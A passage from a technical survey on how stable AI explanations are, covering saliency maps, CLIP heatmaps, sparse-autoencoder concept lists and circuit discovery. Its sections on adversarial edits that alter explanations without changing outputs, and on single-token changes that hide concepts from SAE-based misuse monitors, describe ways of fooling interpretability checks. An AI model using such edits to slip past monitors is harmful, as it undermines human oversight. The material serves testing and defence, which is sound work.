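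An overlap below 30 percent is low, though chance alone would give only about 2 percent. Random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. Noise can replace a top pixel with another a few pixels away, which the overlap counts as a complete miss. The map can therefore still highlight the same region when its top pixels change, and a doctor using it to decide where to take a biopsy might see no difference.

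The tester should choose a measure that fits how people will read the map. If they will look for a region, the tester can sum the scores within patches before choosing the top k, or measure how far the map's centre of mass moves. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the shift in the centre of mass matched their own impression of the change better than overlap or rank correlation did.

### Why small changes can move a map so far

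The change in a gradient map, roughly the second-derivative matrix H times the perturbation δ, can grow with the number of pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues show this with a single-unit model, S = g(w·x). Here w holds the weights, x holds the pixel values and g is a smooth curve. The gradient is g′(w·x)w, so each pixel's score changes by the fraction

(w·δ) g″(w·x) / g′(w·x).

Suppose there are d pixels with weights of equal size, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. If a tester moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the effects add up and w·δ is ε√d, or 100ε for 10,000 pixels. Random changes mostly cancel out, so w·δ is typically about ε however many pixels there are. This helps explain why searching for changes damaged the maps more than random noise did. It also fits the finding that the maps for CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller images, were harder to disrupt.

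But every pixel's score changes by the same fraction, so the order of the scores stays the same, and dividing by their total gives exactly the same map as before. The one-unit model explains why raw gradients are sensitive, but it can't produce a flip.

Suppose a model has two units and takes an image of 20,000 pixels, each with brightness from 0 to 1. One unit covers the left half of the image and the other covers the right half. Each unit multiplies the brightness of its pixels by 0.01, adds up the results, and subtracts a constant to get its total. The model's output is g(left total) + g(right total), where g(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ). The function g, called softplus, is a smoothed ReLU with slope 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

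Now darken every left pixel by 0.004 and brighten every right pixel by 0.004, which is about one brightness level out of 255. Each total moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 0.4:

| | Left total | Right total | Score of each left pixel | Score of each right pixel | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0055 | 0.0045 | 1.396 |
| After | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0045 | 0.0055 | 1.396 |

The top 10,000 pixels have switched from the whole left half to the whole right half, so the overlap is zero, but the output hasn't changed. Random changes of the same size would typically move each total by only about 0.004, so the left half would keep its lead. The worst-case change would also leave the left half ahead if each half had only 100 pixels with weights of 0.1, because it would move each total by just 0.04.

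The scores changed little in this example, with the left half's share of the total falling from 55 to 45 percent. The cutoff caused most of the flip. If g curves more sharply, the scores also change a lot.

### Curvature

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched for input perturbations that would turn a map into any picture they chose. Their search minimised the distance between the current map and the target map plus the change in the network's outputs. They ran it on 100 ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods. The search gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, and made another map spell out a message announcing the manipulation. The classifications never changed, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001. The maps could therefore be manipulated even when the outputs had to stay nearly constant,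 which is a stricter requirement than keeping the same label.

They explain this by the shape of the surface formed by inputs that share one output value. The gradient is perpendicular to that surface, so it points the same way everywhere if the surface is flat. If the surface curves sharply, a small change in the input can turn the gradient a long way. The surfaces in the one-unit model are flat, so the normalised map never changes.

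For networks built from softplus units, Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on this turning. Write n(p) for the gradient at p, scaled to length 1. Then for two nearby inputs p and q with the same output,

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · D(p, q) ≤ βC · D(p, q).

Here λ is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, D(p, q) is the length of the shortest route along the surface, C depends on the network's weights, and β sets how sharply the softplus units bend. The route along a curved surface can be much longer than the straight line between two images, so images that look identical may have very different maps.

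Softplus can be made sharper by raising β in (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)). With β = 20 in the two-unit example, the same perturbation cuts the left half's share of the scores from 98 to 2 percent. The left unit's share of the output also falls, from over 99 percent to less than 1 percent, so this flip is warranted. As β increases, the curve approaches a ReLU and the limit in the theorem grows without bound. Lowering β when computing the map is therefore one way to make the map steadier.

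The theorem gives only an upper limit on the change, so high curvature allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one. It also covers only gradient maps, although the attacks succeeded against all six methods.

### Estimating the local Lipschitz constant

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used their local Lipschitz estimate to compare methods. They searched for the largest ratio with Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new trial using earlier results, because many explanation methods have no usable gradient to guide the search. They allowed 200 trials per search, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower.

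On 100 images of handwritten digits, small perturbations changed the maps from every method, and LIME's changed most. LIME's sensitivity was attributed to its sparse superpixels. For one digit, ordinary random noise changed the LIME map dramatically but barely moved the predicted probability. The full search for perturbations took too much computation to run on more than a few natural photographs. In one of these, the gradient map looked remarkably different after the probability of "bull mastiff" moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

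A limited search can miss the worst case, so the true Lipschitz constants may be higher than these estimates, especially for LIME with its 40 trials. But LIME's run-to-run noise can also inflate the ratio. If noise alone makes two explanations differ by 0.05 and the inputs are 0.001 apart, the ratio is 50. Noise probably doesn't explain all of the variation, since both LIME and SHAP were steady on a simple linear classifier and varied on a neural network. A tester should still measure how much LIME's explanations vary when the input stays the same before comparing its ratio with that of a method without such noise.

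The ratio also depends on the units of the scores. Relative measures like the one from Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* also describes versions that use the input or the model's raw outputs instead of its internal representation.

### Results on newer image models

Saliency maps are still unstable on newer networks, but the ranking of methods depends on the measure. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested six methods on 100 ImageNet images, making 50 small random changes to each. They recorded the largest change in the map, both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the map and the input change. These are four of their results for ResNet101, a standard image classifier (lower is steadier):

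| Method | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.687 | 30.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102.3 |
| Integrated gradients with a blurred reference | 0.175 | 12.5 |
| Their new method | 0.00009 | 1.1 |

SmoothGrad scores better than integrated gradients on the first measure and much worse on the second, probably because its maps contain smaller numbers. In absolute terms, integrated gradients was the least steady method on all six networks in the main comparison. This doesn't contradict the results of Ghorbani and colleagues, who compared it with different methods and measured overlap and rank correlation.

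The new method's lead also shrinks on the relative measure. On ViT-Base, a transformer network, it was about 30 times steadier than the next-best method in absolute terms but only 1.4 times steadier in relative terms. A method can improve its absolute result just by producing smaller scores, which doesn't prevent flips. Neither measure counts how many of the top pixels stay the same, so anyone who wants to know how often the citation flips still has to measure that overlap.

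Vision-language models such as CLIP, which matches images with text, are also vulnerable. CLIP's heatmaps score each patch of an image by its similarity to a word such as "bench". In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) searched for image changes too small to notice that would alter the heatmap but not the prediction. No predicted probability changed by more than 0.004. On ImageNet, only 62 to 71 percent of the top-scoring patches were still among the top-scoring patches after the change, a Jaccard index of 0.45 to 0.55. On the Flickr30k photographs, the index was 0.73 to 0.87.

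The result again depends on the measure. When Babadi and Karimipour attacked three versions of CLIP, the Jaccard index for the top patches was between 0.44 and 0.58, but the rank correlation was between 0.77 and 0.84. A soft overlap that uses every patch's score stayed above 0.98. It is also unclear how much the search contributed, because removing the part of it that targeted the heatmap made the top patches change slightly more (a Jaccard index of 0.72, against 0.79 with that part included).

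Some shifts in CLIP's heatmaps probably reflect real changes in the model. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that printing words on an image shifted the heatmap from the object to the words. Printed words can also change a vision-language model's answer, so a heatmap that stayed on the object could fail to show a real change.

It is also possible to prove that individual pixels will keep their place. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image and count how often each pixel lands in the top K percent. If it lands there (or outside) in more than a share τ of the copies, the pixel is safe, with high confidence, from any change of total length below

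σΦ⁻¹(τ),

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. They compared 12 methods on five ImageNet networks. The best balance of robustness, localisation and faithfulness came from LRP, which passes relevance back through the layers, and RISE, which hides random parts of the image.

These guarantees apply to the map built from the noisy copies, not to the original map, and they cover only very small changes. For example, with σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, the safe length is about 0.1. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 150,000 colour values of a typical input, alters each value by about a fifteenth of one brightness level. Ghorbani and colleagues changed each value by eight levels. A pixel's result might well hold under a larger change, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

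### Results on language models

For language models, attribution methods score tokens, sentences or whole passages instead of pixels. Gradient methods work on each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. *GrAInS* (2025) found that integrated gradients gave the most reliable attributions for both language and vision-language models, though it judged their quality rather than their stability.

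A tester has to check that the model's answer stayed the same before counting flips in its explanation. According to *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, even GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often changed their answers when an image moved by a few pixels or a question was harmlessly reworded.

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on a 14-billion-parameter model that answered questions about stories. In one test, they added random noise to the embeddings. In another, they rewrote sentences from active to passive voice and compared the rankings of matching words. Their method, which includes second derivatives, was the most stable in both tests. They also show that if removing some words changes the embeddings by Δ, a gradient estimate of the effect is off by ½|ΔᵀHΔ|, where H is the Hessian. Curvature can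 therefore make a gradient explanation inaccurate as well as unstable.

In some tests, the steadiest explanation method is the least informative. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 prompts containing a question and several passages. They duplicated, paraphrased or reordered the passages and scored the explanations only when the output stayed the same. A method that removes each part in turn had the steadiest rankings, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.68 for attention weights and 0.31 for their own method.

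In a representative prompt, the removal method gave 92 percent of the credit to the question and 8 percent to one passage. Removing the question disrupts the answer whatever the passages contain, so the question can stay at the top without revealing which passage the model used. Sengupta and colleagues say their own method scores low because it is designed to take credit away from duplicates. That is plausible, but noise could produce the same correlation, and this part of the test used only 20 prompts.

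Removal methods have another weakness when the output is free text. Some, including a LIME-style method described in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), remove sentences from the prompt and measure how likely the model is to repeat its original wording. If the model would now express the same idea in other words, that likelihood drops sharply. The removed sentence then looks important even though it affected only the phrasing.

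Some published stability figures don't measure flips. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) replaced a fifth of the words with synonyms and reported lower average similarity between SHAP explanations, but it compared different texts with the same label rather than each text with its own paraphrase.

*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) comes closer to testing the citation itself. It evaluates a method that identifies which parts of a conversation led a language model to give an unsafe response. After the researchers paraphrased each user message, the method's F1 score (which combines missed items and false alarms) fell from 61.9 to 46.9 for identifying the right conversation turns and from 91.4 to 88.0 for identifying the right stretches of text. The correct answers stayed the same, so the method must have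 changed some of its citations. The fall in F1 probably understates the number of flips, because replacing one wrong turn with another doesn't change the score.

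## Testing sparse autoencoder concept lists

A tester can see exactly where an SAE's cutoff lies. Each latent's score, its entry in Wh + b, is a linear function of the activation h, so a small change in h changes the score only slightly. Any jump comes from φ, which selects the scores to keep. The encoder has no random step, so the noise floor for a given activation is zero.

### Where the encoder can jump

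ReLU keeps every positive score, and TopK keeps the k highest. JumpReLU, a third common choice, gives each latent its own learned threshold, keeps scores above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose an SAE reads a sentence about a port, and a small edit raises the score for "trade" by 0.03 and lowers the score for "weather" by 0.02. TopK keeps two latents, and JumpReLU has a threshold of 0.60 for each latent:

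| Latent | Score | After ReLU | After TopK | After JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 2.00 → 2.00 | 2.00 → 2.00 | 2.00 → 2.00 | 2.00 → 2.00 |
| Ships | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.61 → 0 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| Trade | 0.59 → 0.62 | 0.59 → 0.62 | 0 → 0.62 | 0 → 0.62 |
| Weather | 0.01 → −0.01 | 0.01 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

With ReLU, no value moves by more than 0.03, and the list loses only "weather", which was barely active. TopK replaces "ships" with "trade", although the score for "ships" stayed the same. JumpReLU adds "trade" without removing anything, because each latent activates independently of the others. But "trade" enters at 0.62, since a JumpReLU latent can't rise gradually from zero.

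*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) notes that a TopK encoder has to switch off an active latent whenever it switches on a new one. BatchTopK, a variant, avoids this at inference by replacing the ranking with an estimated threshold.

A list of only the two strongest latents flips under all three functions, because "trade" overtakes "ships" each time. A smoother encoder can't prevent this. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a Lipschitz bound for the best code under a new training objective, but the bound applies to the latents' values, not to which of them are active.

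### One changed token

Li and colleagues tested JumpReLU SAEs on two of Google's Gemma 2 models and a TopK SAE on Meta's Llama 3. They used short texts from four datasets: harmful instructions, business headlines, positive film reviews and sentences about the arts. They paired each text with an unrelated one, such as a sports headline. For each dataset and SAE, they kept 200 pairs whose concept lists overlapped by less than 30 percent (35 percent for the smaller Gemma model). They added the words "The previous sentence is about" after each text and read the concepts at the last token, where information about the topic should have accumulated.

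They then searched for the one-token change that altered the list most. They ran a separate search for each position in the text and one for an extra token at the end, and averaged the results. Overlap with the original concepts fell to roughly 20 to 30 percent, about as low as the overlap between the unrelated texts. In the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views", replacing "Depot" with a programming term left an overlap of 24 percent. Since the 20 to 30 percent range comes from averaging over positions, someone free to choose the position could reduce the overlap further.

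The search could also make a text's concept list more similar to that of a chosen text. Changing "sales" to "defenses" in "Federated sales decline in August" raised the overlap between its list and that of a headline about a runner from 27 to 61 percent.

Other searches tried to switch a single latent on or off. They succeeded for more than 60 percent of the chosen latents, and for about 90 percent when the aim was to switch off an active one. Because each search targeted only one latent, this doesn't mean that 90 percent of a list can be switched off at once. The searches consistently failed to switch on the latents with the lowest scores, probably because many of them never respond to any input.

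Replacing one word with a synonym had a much smaller effect. Average overlap was between 66 and 73 percent, depending on the model and SAE, and none of the selected latents switched on or off. The failure to switch any on is uninformative, because even a deliberate search couldn't activate those latents. The failure to switch any off is more interesting, because those latents were the strongest in the original text and a worst-case search could usually remove them.

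This is partly reassuring for an auditor who reads only the top few concepts. Ordinary rewording seems to leave the strongest concepts active, so most of the changes are probably among the weaker ones. But if a concept drops from fourth to ninth place, she would see a flip even though the concept is still active. The overlap figures cover the whole active list, so they don't measure how often synonyms change the top five. Before concluding that a concept is no longer active, she should look for it further down the list.

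The synonym test is not reassuring if the writer of a text wants to hide something. In "Colgate to cut workforce", replacing "to" moved one latent from 4th place to 1,247th. Engineers who use latents to watch for misuse therefore need the worst-case figures, while someone studying how a model processes ordinary news can rely more on the synonym test.

### Which concepts drop out

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that the latents near the cutoff are the ones that flip. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, compared the active latents for each text with those for a paraphrase, and grouped the latents by how far their scores stood above the cutoff. In the group closest to the cutoff, 94.1 percent dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6 percent in the group furthest above it. One latent held the last of 128 places by a margin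 of 0.022 and fell to 155th after paraphrasing. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar effect from noise added inside a TopK encoder, where the noise first affected which latents were selected.

This is the same kind of near-tie as in the loan letter, and the tester can measure the margin before changing the text. The exact percentages may not hold in ordinary use, because Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over each whole text before encoding them, while SAEs usually encode one token's activations at a time.

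Concepts near the end of a longer list are less stable. When Huang and colleagues raised k from 32 to 128, the chance that a rare latent (one active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs) survived a paraphrase fell from 0.645 to 0.497. The share of examples with almost no gap at the cutoff rose from 10 to 54 percent. Yet the SAE reconstructed the model's activations more accurately as k grew, so a developer who chose k by reconstruction error alone would pick the least stable list.

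Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whole-sentence rewordings that native speakers had checked. On Gemma 3 27B, the concept lists before and after rewording had an average Jaccard index of 0.63. For lists of equal size, that is an overlap of about 77 percent, which is higher than the overlap after a single synonym swap in the tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3. One likely reason is that the Gemma 3 SAEs activated only 10 to 20 latents per token, so fewer weak latents could enter or leave the list. But the two studies also differ in their models and in where they read the list.

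Some concepts go missing for reasons other than near-ties. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) had a language model write texts similar to those that activate a latent, then checked whether the latent responded to the new texts too. Of 1,347 latents that seemed easy to interpret, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. Poor imitation by the language model did not explain these failures. People judging blind rated 79 percent of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of genuine examples.

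The absence of "harmful request" from a list is weak evidence that the request is harmless. Sometimes a more specific latent activates in place of a general one, which researchers call absorption. For example, "algebra" may be active while "maths" is not. This counts as a flip, but a reader who sees "algebra" loses no information.

Bolik and colleagues compared the latents for a noun in a sentence such as "This is a shovel" with those for the same noun after one or more adjectives, as in "This is a yellow shovel". Typically 20 to 60 percent of the noun's latents switched off, and the loss grew with each adjective. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the noun's concepts should have remained, with those for yellow added. Absorption is probably not the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce it showed much the same pattern.

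In the model's middle layers, around 60 percent of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. The model had computed something that matched the concept, but a list taken from one later layer left it out. By reading several layers, the auditor could tell whether a concept was never there or had dropped out by the layer she chose.

### Is the SAE at fault?

Li and colleagues argue that their edits changed the SAE's concept list much more than they changed the model's own activations. To test this, they trained linear probes on those activations to detect each dataset's broad topic, such as whether a headline was about business or whether a prompt was harmful. Every probe was at least 90 percent accurate on the original texts. On 600 edited texts per probe, the share of cases the probe missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The models also rarely mentioned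 the out-of-place token when they summarised the edited texts.

The probes show that the broad topic survived, which is a real concern for an engineer who relies on SAE latents to detect harmful prompts. But they can't show that finer concepts stayed the same. A probe for "business" may still classify "Federated defenses decline in August" as business news, even though the text no longer mentions sales. A latent for retail sales should then switch off, and one for defence might reasonably switch on.

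The comparison is also uneven because it sets one broad category in the model against dozens of narrow concepts in the SAE. A fairer test would train the same probe on the SAE's output. If that probe also kept working, the SAE would have preserved the topic as well as the model did, and the disagreement would be about details. Testing a particular flip requires a probe for the concept that flipped.

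The overlap measure can exaggerate the loss too. Suppose a text has 50 active latents, and an odd token adds 20 strong new ones without switching any off. The top 50 now contain only 30 of the originals, so the overlap falls to 60 percent even though every original concept is still active. This crowding can't explain the whole result, because the searches on Gemma 2 usually did switch latents off, which happens in a JumpReLU SAE only when a latent's own score falls below its threshold.

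The scores before the cutoff can help separate the two causes. If w is a latent's row in the matrix W, a change Δh in the model's activation changes the latent's score by w·Δh. When "trade" moves from 0.59 to 0.62, the model has hardly changed and the cutoff causes the flip. If a score falls from 3.0 to 0.2, the activation must have moved by at least 2.8 divided by the length of w. The encoder didn't cause that flip, but the tester still has to find out whether the model uses that direction. The edit may have moved the model across one of the steep boundaries described earlier, or changed the activation in a way that later layers ignore.

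Ranks are a poor substitute for scores here because an SAE can have over 100,000 latents, and thousands of them may have nearly equal scores. A fall from 4th to 1,247th place may therefore reflect only a small drop in score. In the adjective experiment, about 80 percent of the lost latents that had been active earlier ended with scores near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. This suggests that the adjectives mostly removed support for these latents rather than actively suppressing them, but it doesn't show how far the scores fell.

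A flip on a synonym may also be correct if the latent tracks spelling. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that latents that don't reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random start are active less often than those that do, and their descriptions more often mention word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. If such a latent responds to the letters in "purchase", it should stop activating when the word becomes "buy", and a label that calls it "shopping" would be wrong. Huang and colleagues also leave open whether the rare latents they lost stood for concepts that a person would recognise.

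Many of the changes are systematic. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) varied 1,000 prompts and recorded the effects on 27 SAEs from eight language models. In every SAE, irrelevant context and formatting wrappers moved the latents more than small changes to words or punctuation did. Mei and Ma then picked out the latents that repeatedly moved in the same direction and tested them on new variations. These latents moved the same way 95 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for latents chosen at random from the same candidates.

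The changes also affected a safety monitor. Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers to judge prompts from the SAE's latents, then froze the classifiers and varied the prompts. At most 20 of these recurring latents accounted for 43 percent of the total effect on the classifier for a Gemma model and 56 percent for a Llama model. Because the classifiers use the SAE's output and are not part of the language model, this result shows that flips can disturb a monitor built on an SAE, but not that the model's own computation changed.

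### Does meaning change in step with the number of edits?

The claim that one changed token should leave the concept list mostly intact rests on an assumption about meaning. Li and colleagues suppose that every text has a true set of concepts, and that for any two texts x and x′,

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ c(x, x′) ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′).

Here d is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, c is the distance between their true concepts, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. This is a bi-Lipschitz condition, which limits the rate of change from below as well as from above.

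The lower limit is too strong because it implies that every edit changes the meaning, which rules out perfect synonyms. Karne gives a cleaner counterexample from Serbian, which has two alphabets and a fixed rule for converting one into the other. Switching alphabets can change almost every token in a sentence while keeping exactly the same words and meaning. The concept lists for the two versions had an average Jaccard index of 0.73, so the lists depend partly on how the text is written.

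The upper limit has the opposite problem. Any two different texts are at least one edit apart, so if there is a maximum possible difference in meaning, setting L₂ equal to it always satisfies the condition. But an L₂ that large allows a single token to change the meaning completely, so the assumption gives no reason to expect a steady list. L₂ has to be small to support the conclusion, and it can't be small for every text, because adding the word "not" can reverse a text's meaning in one edit.

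A defender of discrete concepts would reject the assumption and argue that most edits should change no concepts, while a few should replace one concept with another, even if they involve few tokens. The worst-case search is especially open to this objection because it picks tokens for their effect on the list, not for how little they change the meaning. Many of the tokens it found are fragments of computer code or foreign words. A programming term in the middle of a headline is a real change that a reader could notice, and the SAE may have detected it too.

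The synonym result depends much less on the assumption, since it requires only that swapping one word for a synonym leaves most of a sentence's concepts in place. The overlap still fell by about 30 percent, which is better evidence of unwarranted flips than the more extreme worst-case figures. Testers who want to keep the worst-case search could have people rate how much each edit it finds changes the meaning, and count only the flips that follow edits that preserve it.

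### Steadier SAEs and possible replacements

Huang and colleagues tried training the SAE to leave a larger gap at the cutoff, but this repair worked badly. Although it halved the share of examples near the cutoff, it also quadrupled the reconstruction error and reduced the survival rate of rare latents from 0.585 to 0.428.

They had more success with a narrower aim. Their training method is designed to keep the score of each latent active on a text above those of the competitors just below the cutoff when the text is paraphrased. On GPT-2 texts that they had not used to choose the method, the survival rate for rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The benefit was much smaller on Qwen 2.5 (0.929 to 0.946), and on Gemma 2 the rate fell slightly, from 0.647 to 0.639.

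Part of the gain on GPT-2 may come from latents that have become harder to switch off in general. The share of active latents that survived a true paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755. But the gap between that share and the share that survived a mismatched paraphrase barely changed, from 0.238 to 0.248, which implies that survival under a mismatched paraphrase also rose, from about 0.45 to 0.51. A concept list that stays the same when the subject changes fails to reflect that change, so testers should always include unrelated texts as a control. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this opposite problem by looking for changes that matter to a task but barely affect the SAE's latents.

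An SAE's width, meaning its number of latents, may matter too. Tian and colleagues found that wider SAEs responded less reliably on average across seven designs. Huang and colleagues varied width and k separately on GPT-2 and attribute the loss of rare latents almost entirely to k. But their widest GPT-2 dictionary had 12,288 latents, while Tian and colleagues tested SAEs with up to about a million, so the two results may apply to different ranges of width.

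Transcoders and crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, probably share the weakness. A transcoder uses sparse latents to approximate how one of the model's layers transforms its input, and a crosscoder uses one set of latents for several layers. Li and colleagues expect both to be vulnerable because neither is trained to be robust, but they did not test either. If a transcoder's encoder ends in TopK or JumpReLU, it has the same points at which a small change can switch a latent on or off.

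Some researchers prefer reading the model's own neurons to using learned latents. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, defends this approach with three findings. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, and the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represented related concepts. None of these findings concerns stability when the input changes slightly. A neuron whose output means the same thing at layers 10 and 20 could still be active for one wording of a sentence and inactive for another.

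Citing neurons instead of SAE latents would settle one part of the dispute, because neurons are part of the model, whereas a latent is a learned approximation to something in it. If a neuron stops activating, something in the model has certainly changed, even if the change is too small to matter. But a model has too many neurons for anyone to read them all, so an explanation would still have to pick the strongest few, and two neurons with nearly equal contributions could swap places in the ranking as easily as two latents.

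## Testing circuits

A circuit cites parts of the model itself, so a tester can keep those parts, disable the rest, and check whether the model still behaves the same way. But changing the prompts can change most of the circuit. In two studies from June 2026, one team concludes from this that the model does the same task in several ways, while the other concludes that the search picks different parts of a single mechanism.

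### How researchers find a circuit

Circuit studies mostly use simple tasks with a clear right answer. In indirect object identification, for example, the model reads "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave the ball to" and should continue with "Anna". An altered prompt replaces the second "Tom" with "Lucy", so "Anna" is no longer the clear answer.

Activation patching scores an edge exactly by replacing its value with the one from the altered prompt and measuring the change in the output. Here the output is how strongly the model favors "Anna" over "Tom".

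The score of edge e is

S(e) = Y(x, e′) − Y(x, e),

where Y is the preference, x is the original prompt, and e and e′ stand for the edge's values on the original and altered prompts. If patching lowers the preference from 3.0 to 1.8, the score is −1.2.

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges, so scoring them all this way takes tens of thousands of runs per prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates every score from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. It multiplies the difference between each edge's values in the two runs by the gradient of the output with respect to that edge.

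The estimate is exact only if the output changes at a constant rate. Suppose the output equals the edge's value up to a maximum of 1, and the value is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP's estimate is zero. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over steps between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does for images. Here the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives the true effect of 1.

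The last step is pruning. ACDC, a common alternative to keeping the top k edges, removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. Earlier removals stay in place as it continues.

ACDC can cause flips when a model has redundant edges. Suppose edges A and B carry the same information and either is enough. Removing A changes the output by less than ACDC's threshold, so ACDC removes it, which makes B essential. If a slightly different set of prompts pushes A's effect just above the threshold, ACDC keeps A and removes B. The circuit then cites A instead of B, although the model used both throughout.

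### One prompt or a whole dataset

If a tester slightly edits a single prompt and its new circuit has different edges, the explanation has flipped in the same sense as when a loan letter changes.

Most published circuits are based on scores averaged over many prompts. With 1,000 prompts, editing one moves the average by only a thousandth of the change in that prompt's score, so testers change the whole set. The result shows how well the sampled prompts determine the circuit, and is only indirect evidence about the effect of small input changes.

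An averaged circuit can be steady even if the circuits for individual prompts vary a lot. If half the prompts rely on edge A and half on edge B, the averaged circuit may include both every time it is computed, although no single prompt uses both. Someone who wants to explain a particular output needs a circuit for the prompt that produced it, and can't assume that circuit will be as steady as the average.

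### How much circuits change

Méloux and colleagues calculated exact edge effects in GPT-2 small for each prompt separately. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. The effects were exact, so measurement error doesn't explain this variation. With edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the uncertainty to a tenth of the standard deviation, or about 5 percent of the mean for exact effects and over 10 percent for the estimates. That is precise enough to decide whether to include an edge far above the cutoff, but edges within a few percent of it could still enter or leave the circuit when the prompts change.

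They then used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and completing a span of years with a later year. They changed the data in three ways and compared the resulting circuits. The paraphrase test left out agreement, so the last column below averages only the five combinations of model and task that appear in the detailed results for all three tests:

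| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index, all results | Mean Jaccard index, five shared combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Resampling here means drawing prompts from the dataset at random, with repeats allowed, until the new set is as large as the old one. This typically leaves out about 37 percent of the original prompts. Surprisingly, resampling did more damage than rewriting the prompts, and the gap is even wider in the like-for-like comparison.

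Part of the reason may be that the resampled circuits were worse to begin with. For Llama 3.2 1B on indirect object identification, they disagreed with the full model on 66 percent of prompts, compared with 16 percent for the paraphrase circuits. The figures therefore don't show that paraphrasing is inherently the milder change.

The choice of settings can matter more than the data. On the year task with the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only 3, a Jaccard index of 0.086. The versions differed only in how they combined scores across prompts and which replacement values they used. Yet the circuits' outputs disagreed with the full model's on 19 and 20 percent of prompts. This isn't a flip, because no input changed, but a developer could defend publishing either circuit, much as a lender can defend more than one reference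 group.

However, the search doesn't pick edges at random. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for GPT-2 small on the year task, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared, though only 7 of those appeared in more than 80 percent of the circuits.

Better scoring can remove some of the variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes a score that weights each gradient by how far the edge's value moved during that step, whereas EAP-IG weights every step equally. When the effects of several branches simply add up, the new score provably ranks the branches in the right order, which the EAP-IG score sometimes fails to do. Across samples of 1,000 prompts, the new method's circuits were often steadier than those from EAP-IG, and otherwise about as steady.

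### A bar of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89 percent of their components.

Of the eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on the agreement task cleared the bar, producing the same circuit every time. The next best result was 0.69. A developer who adopted the bar would therefore have to attach a warning to most circuits found this way.

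The bar is much stricter for small circuits. Two circuits with seven edges each that differ in one edge have a Jaccard index of 0.75 and fail, while two with 700 edges each can differ in 77 and still pass. Some circuits in the settings test had fewer than ten edges, so their low index may reflect only a few edges swapped near the cutoff.

Like other stability scores, the threshold doesn't test faithfulness. Two circuits that fail it may do the same job through different edges, and a tester has to run them to find out.

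### Different sentence templates

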